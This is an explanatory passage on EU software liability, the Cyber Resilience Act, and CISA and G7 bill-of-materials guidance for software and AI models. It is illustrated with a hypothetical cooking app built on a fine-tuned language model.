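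These high-risk rules were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. The cooking app is unlikely to count as high-risk.

### Who pays?

The Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. Liability is strict, so a customer who sues over an app does not have to prove that the firm was careless, only that the app was defective and that the defect harmed her. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once she has shown that it is likely.

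The firm is liable for her injury even if the mistake was already in Basil. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well, and she may then claim the full amount from either. Basil's maker could defend itself by showing that the app's design caused the defect. Both sides would want to test whether the original model also recommends peanuts, which they can do only if somebody has kept an exact copy.

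The customer who lost his photos can claim from the firm, which sold a product containing the volunteer's software. He cannot claim from the volunteer, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The attacker's involvement does not reduce what the firm owes the customer. A firm can also be liable for harm caused by its failure to supply a security update.

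The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. A shopper who misses a return deadline because a chatbot misstated it would need another legal basis for a claim. So would a company whose cloud keys were stolen through LiteLLM.

### A bill of materials for the app

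The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to produce a machine-readable bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. They do not have to publish it, but must give it to authorities who need it to check compliance.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in Europe, Asia and elsewhere, asks for more. It defines 17 data fields. Nine describe the list itself, such as who made it, when, and with which tool. The other eight describe each component:

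| Field | Cooking app | pantry-scan | pixel-unpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The Lyon firm | The volunteer | Unknown |
| Version | 3.2 | 2.4.1 | 0.9.7 |
| Identifier | The firm's product number | pkg:npm/pantry-scan@2.4.1 | pkg:npm/pixel-unpack@0.9.7 |
| Hash (SHA-256, shortened) | 71c0… | 9f2c… | e83a… |
| License | Proprietary | MIT | MIT |
| Relationship | The product itself | Included in the app | Included in pantry-scan |

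(The component's name is the eighth field, and the hash row combines two.)

Suppose the vulnerability is really in pixel-unpack, which pantry-scan uses to open compressed images. A firm that lists only its top-level dependencies, as the Act allows, won't find pixel-unpack on its list. A firm that followed CISA's guidance would also list transitive dependencies and find it in seconds. This matters because most packages affected by Log4Shell depended on Log4j only transitively.

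CISA also suggests listing copied code as a separate component derived from the original. If SGLang's developers had done this with the code they took from vLLM, SGLang users could have found the same flaw by searching for vLLM.

The maker of a component list can sign it, but a valid signature does not show that the list is complete. CISA does not include accuracy in its minimum requirements and suggests analyzing the finished program to find missing components. In the same document, CISA states that recipients can now expect accurate data because tools have improved, but it gives no measurements to support this.

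### Adding the model and its data

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of additional entries for AI systems. It is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, expects it to help companies meet some duties under the AI Act. The entries cover the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance, as well as the list itself. For the cooking app, the main ones might look like this:

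| Field | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Basil 1.0 | Basil-Cook | Recipes-50k |
| Producer | A research laboratory | The Lyon firm | The Lyon firm |
| Hash | Of the original weights | Of the new weights | Of the dataset file |
| Origin | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned from Basil 1.0 | 40,000 recipes from cookbooks and 10,000 written by another model, Saffron |
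| Training or use | Pretraining on web text, details unknown | Three passes over Recipes-50k | Fine-tuning |
| Known limits or contents | Weak at arithmetic | Not tested on medical diets | No personal data |

Basil-Cook started with Basil's weights and was then trained on recipes that Saffron generated. If Saffron often fails to list peanuts as an ingredient in satay sauce, Basil-Cook may have learned the same mistake. The firm can discover the connection only because the dataset entry names Saffron instead of listing "50,000 recipes, various sources".

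Cesarano and Monperrus consider this a basic difference from ordinary software. A model may descend from several others through merging or distillation, and existing tools record these links only in part. Suppose that developers record each parent with a probability of 80%. After three rounds of fine-tuning, with one parent each, the chance of a complete record is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. If every model in those three generations came from merging two others, there would be 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 links, and the chance would fall to

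0.8^14 ≈ 0.04

The 80% figure is invented, but missing records are common. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Cesarano and Monperrus, found that information about models' origins on Hugging Face is widely incomplete and rarely signed. Companies leave some of these gaps deliberately because they regard their training methods as trade secrets or fear lawsuits over their data. Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed statements that reveal only what others need to know about a model's ancestry, but say companies may not provide them without pressure from regulators or customers.

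A complete bill of materials would still not show whether the model works well. The hash of Basil-Cook identifies the right file but does not reveal the peanut sauce error. The G7 group itself writes that a bill of materials is not sufficient and has to be connected to vulnerability scanners and security notices. This works better for a fault like the one in pixel-unpack, where a notice can name the faulty version, than for a mistake in the weights that nobody has noticed.

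### Volunteers and small firms

When the Cyber Resilience Act was still a draft, open-source organizations feared it would make them answer for other people's products. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, warned in 2023 that it could become liable for products containing code it had given away.

The final Act excludes free components unless their makers earn money from them. It also excludes people who only contribute code to someone else's project, and a registry is not responsible for packages merely because it hosts them. Maintainers may accept donations if they do not intend to make a profit, but a volunteer who starts charging more for support than it costs to provide could become a manufacturer under the Act.

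Foundations and companies that support free software intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "open-source software stewards". They must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. From December 2027 they must also report exploited vulnerabilities in projects they help develop. They cannot be fined for breaching these duties.

This addresses maintainers' fear of liability better than the problem of unpaid work. Manufacturers will have a legal reason to send maintainers more questions and vulnerability reports, and PHP's small security team already receives many useless ones. The duty to share fixes should help, but the Act does not require manufacturers to pay for maintenance. It allows for voluntary security assessments of free software, which manufacturers could fund.

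Small firms complain instead that they must prepare without knowing all the details. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reports that manufacturers still lack the technical standards they need for some of the simpler assessments. However, most products will not need an outside assessor, and the Act provides for training, simplified documents and lower assessment fees. Small firms also face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under the Product Liability Directive, a small maker of software components can agree with its customer that the customer will not reclaim compensation from it.

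### The United States

CISA's guidance urges organizations to ask their suppliers for bills of materials, but it creates no new requirements. Asking works best for buyers large enough to insist. Compensation for defective products is mostly a matter of US state law.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to anyone who sells a covered product in the EU, including American companies, which will need a software bill of materials for those products by December 2027.
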